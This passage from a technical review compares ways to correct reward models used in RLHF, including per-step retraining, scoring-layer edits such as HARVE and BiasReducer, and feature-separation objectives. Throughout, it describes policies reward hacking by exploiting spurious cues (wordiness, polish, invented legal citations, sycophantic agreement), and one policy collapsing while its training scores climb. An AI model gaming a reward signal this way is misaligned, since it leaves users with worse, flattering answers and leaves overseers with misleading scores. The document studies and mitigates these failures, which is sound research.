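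Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to reach a stable end point. Wolf and colleagues define a stable reward model as one that would not change if the developer trained a policy against it and then retrained it on that policy's answers. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. For example, under the optimum formula with β at 0.1, adding half a point to an answer's score multiplies its odds by about 148. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an overseer trained together can also settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

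### Retraining at every step

Retraining has kept up with the policy in at least one setting, mathematics problems with known answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step. A program that compares final answers with the known solution picks one of the policy's correct answers. A language model then rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and the program checks the rewrite. The reward model trains on the pair with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

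These pairs are label-changing edits of the policy's current answers, so they change as the policy changes. The method doesn't use the old reward model to choose or label them. The checking program is strict. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers. This strictness suits the method, which needs only one reliable example per problem.

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

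| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% |

With the fixed reward model, the training scores rose to nearly 1.0 while the policy got worse. The collapse may have been larger than the table suggests, since the five published scores for that policy average 29.2%, not 38.9%. When the reward model was updated, the training scores stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy on a separate test remained close to 90%.

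The updates therefore prevented a severe failure, but the final policy was only half a point better than one trained with the checking program alone. The method also depends on that program. For counselling or creative writing, no program can confirm that one reply is good and an edited copy is bad, so a developer would need people or another overseer to label the pairs in every round.

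## Are other corrections better than edited data?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) retrains the model on edited pairs and relies on gradient descent to learn what the pairs have in common. Some newer methods instead locate a cue inside the reward model and remove it, and others change the training objective so that the model separates real features from spurious ones. Several of these methods still need edited pairs, so comparing them with CDA partly means comparing two ways of using the same data.

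### Editing the scoring layer

Most reward models turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, w·h. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) change only the weights w. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one with one of 13 faults. Eight of the faults, such as citing invented court cases or dropping a necessary caveat, concern law and policy. For these eight, GPT-5-mini inserted the fault into the good answer and kept the length almost the same, so these pairs are label-changing edits.

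For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal faults that the model handles worst. It takes the training pairs in which the model scores the hacked answer higher, averages the change in h from good to hacked, and scales the result to length 1. With a single direction v, the edit is

new w = w − α(w·v)v

Suppose a model's score is accuracy + 0.5 × polish, and hacked answers are one unit less accurate than good answers but three units more polished. The hacked answers then score 0.5 higher. With α at 1, the weights become 1.05 for accuracy and 0.35 for polish, and the hacked and good answers tie. The good answers score higher only if α is above 1, which may be why the researchers chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for all eight models. Polish still has a positive weight, so the edited model would give the more polished of two equally accurate answers a higher score.

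The comparison method fine-tuned each reward model on the same hacked pairs, mixed with three or five ordinary preference pairs for each hacked one. The table averages the published results for the eight models. The last three columns show how often a model scored the better answer higher.

| Correction | Training pairs | Targeted faults | Other faults | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
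| Fine-tuning, 3:1 | 157 hacked, 471 ordinary | 68.0% | 80.7% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning, 5:1 | 157 hacked, 785 ordinary | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 157 hacked | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

HARVE used all 157 pairs to choose its targets, but only about 35 per model to compute the directions. On the targeted faults, it beat fine-tuning for every model. The paper's text gives its average lead over the better fine-tuning method as 13.7 points, but the published scores imply 16.6. On the other faults, 5:1 fine-tuning did better than HARVE for five of the eight models, and HARVE made three models worse.

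The comparison favours HARVE in some respects. The researchers tuned α separately for each model, using another 79 pairs and RM-Bench, so the RM-Bench gain is not an independent test. Fine-tuning used the same settings throughout and trained only a small set of added weights, an approach that had failed to correct length bias for Kim and colleagues. It also had to cover all eight legal faults. The result is good evidence that a few dozen edited pairs are more effective in a scoring-layer edit than in light fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about training on the hundreds of thousands of comparisons that Kim and colleagues used.

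Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. In one 3-billion-parameter model, HARVE raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered it on mathematics from 36.2% to 28.9%.

### Removing a cue's direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe the activation method that Lamparth and colleagues later discussed alongside post-hoc length calibration. It subtracts a direction p from h instead of from w. If the scoring layer is linear, the result is the same:

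w·[h − α(p·h)p] = [w − α(w·p)p]·h

The important difference from HARVE is in the pairs. For length, Fein and colleagues compare a correct solution with a wordier version that is also correct. For uncertainty, they compare "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". As in label-preserving edits, only the cue is meant to change. With α at 1, the score no longer responds to the direction. In the accuracy-and-polish example, this would set the weight on polish to zero and leave the weight on accuracy unchanged.

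They tested five reward models and found that the method worked well for two cues and partly for a third:

- **Length.** Four newer models penalized wordy solutions to mathematics problems. One from the Allen Institute for AI scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time if the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% if it was wordy. The correction raised the second figure to 75.5%.
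- **Uncertainty.** Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, the average loss was about zero.
- **Position.** The models' accuracy depended on where the correct answer stood in a list of options. The correction greatly reduced this in the oldest model but had little effect on some of the others.

Sycophancy persisted after the correction. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and measured how often the reward model favoured it. On one set of tasks, when the suggestion was wrong and the Allen Institute's model would otherwise have been right, the correction lowered acceptance only from 55.4% to 52.4%. When the suggestion was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, acceptance fell from 78.0% to 19.6%, so the correction removed mostly useful agreement.

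Agreeing with the user is good only if the user is right, and a single direction can't express that condition. Edited pairs could express it if the same answer were labeled differently after a correct suggestion than after an incorrect one.

Fein and colleagues also found weak preferences for text typical of particular language models, and no single direction captured these.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed length, position and uncertainty together. The scores changed much more. In one model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.0. For a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty, shrinking every gap by this factor would be like making the penalty four times as strong. The researchers tested best-of-64 selection but did not train a policy.

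### Choosing the cues for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits the scoring layer, but it compares the edited reward model with two kinds of data augmentation and trains policies with the edited model. The method starts with a list of seven cues, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It learns how the reward model represents each cue from controlled rewrites and from natural differences between answers. For a new dataset, it uses the answers, but not the labels, to find the cues that most affect the scores, and removes up to four of them.

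The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict contains human preferences that go against style, and JudgeBiasBench covers several biases.

| Correction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning with RRM's method | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning on edited pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
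| BiasReducer | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer had the best averages, though RRM beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Part of BiasReducer's advantage comes from adapting to each benchmark, which the fine-tuned models could not do. A single edit chosen in advance gained 1.0 point on JudgeBiasBench, less than the 3.5 points from fine-tuning on edited pairs.

The researchers then trained two small policies with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of one reward model. A Claude model rated the answers. With the edited reward model, one policy's quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, and the other's stayed at about 4.0. Both policies wrote shorter answers and were less sycophantic than when trained with the original. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, but the researchers chose the reward model that had gained most from editing on two of the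 three benchmarks. They didn't train policies with the two fine-tuned alternatives, so we can't tell from this experiment which correction produces the best policy.

### Separating real features during training

Other methods build the separation into training. Yang and colleagues split the reward model's representation into two parts and compute the score from only the first. They add a scoring layer trained to predict preferences from the second part, and train the representation to make that prediction fail. A further penalty limits how much information the first part can hold.

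To test this, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to the test answers. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data, and the divided model's was 1.7 points lower.

Why the method works is unclear. If length predicts preferences in the training data, removing predictive information from the second part should move length into the first, where it affects the score. The limit on the first part may exclude weaker cues, but nothing in the objective identifies length as spurious.

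Lu and colleagues measure the error in reconstructing the prompt from each answer and add k × (error for the chosen answer − error for the rejected one) to the score difference inside the usual loss. If the chosen answer has the smaller error, this term is negative, so the model must widen the score gap to reach the same loss. In effect, the final score includes a bonus for answers that reveal what the prompt asked.

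On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way was about a point more accurate than their version of RRM, but at 2 billion parameters RRM was ahead by a point. The bonus can be harmful when the right answer is a refusal, because a refusal may contain little about the request. Compared with ordinary training, this method lowered safety accuracy by 1.5 points in the larger model and 4.2 points in the smaller one, and RRM lowered it further.

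Asking annotators why they preferred something gives more direct information about the cue. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour. The researchers attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each preference and converted it into a direction in the representation. The part of the representation along that direction had to explain the preference, and the rest had to give both robots' behaviour equal scores, as a tie label would.

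When the researchers swapped the colours in the picking task, accuracy was 82% with reasons and 60% without them. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the preferences had reasons. However, a program supplied the reasons, and they were always correct. Annotators' explanations of why they preferred a long answer may be less reliable.

### What each method requires

The first row of the table covers edited pairs for a named cue, as in Bharadwaj et al. and Kim et al.

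| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Known side effect | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | The cue and the right label for each pair | Rewriting and fine-tuning | May penalize the cue | Yes, by Kim and colleagues |
| HARVE | Examples of each fault | A small set of checked pairs | Some other faults get worse | No |
| Fein and colleagues | The cue | Contrasting pairs | Loses useful agreement | No |
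| BiasReducer | A list of cues | Rewrites and a small encoder | Small gains or losses in accuracy elsewhere not ruled out | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No list of cues | Training with extra components | Slightly less accurate on one mathematics test | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | No list of cues | Several answers per prompt, then full training | Lower safety accuracy | No, best-of-8 only |
| Hwang and colleagues | True reasons for some preferences | Collecting reasons, then full training | The strict version can suppress legitimate differences | Yes, in simulation |

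Scoring-layer edits take the least compute to repeat when a developer finds a new fault, because they need no gradient updates to the reward model. But they require access to the model's internals, and they can only reweight information already in its representation, h. If h doesn't distinguish a real court case from an invented one, no change to the scoring weights, w, will make the score distinguish them. Retraining can change the representation, given enough examples.

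Changing the objective can still overcorrect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that setting its training penalty too high minimized the measured bias but caused a large drop in RewardBench accuracy.

### Combining them with edited data

A developer could use one set of edited pairs for both corrections by retraining the reward model on some of them, then using the rest to find and remove any remaining direction. The order matters because retraining changes h and makes directions computed earlier unreliable. *HARVE* and *BiasReducer* compare editing with fine-tuning in their main experiments but don't combine them. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features without retraining and presents its method as a complement to retraining.

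The training objectives can be used with edited data too. Lu and colleagues could add their reconstruction term to a loss that includes edited pairs, but they leave such combinations to future work. A rewriter could use annotators' reasons to decide which attribute to change. Penalties written during training act on the finished score, so a developer can use them with any of these reward models.

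*RewardExplainer* (2026) already combines diagnosis with editing. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and keeps those that seem unrelated to quality. A rewriter then adds each suspected cue to rejected answers, and the developer fine-tunes the reward model on the edited data. This reduces the need to guess cues in advance, but the training pairs are still mixed, so the model can learn to penalize the cue.
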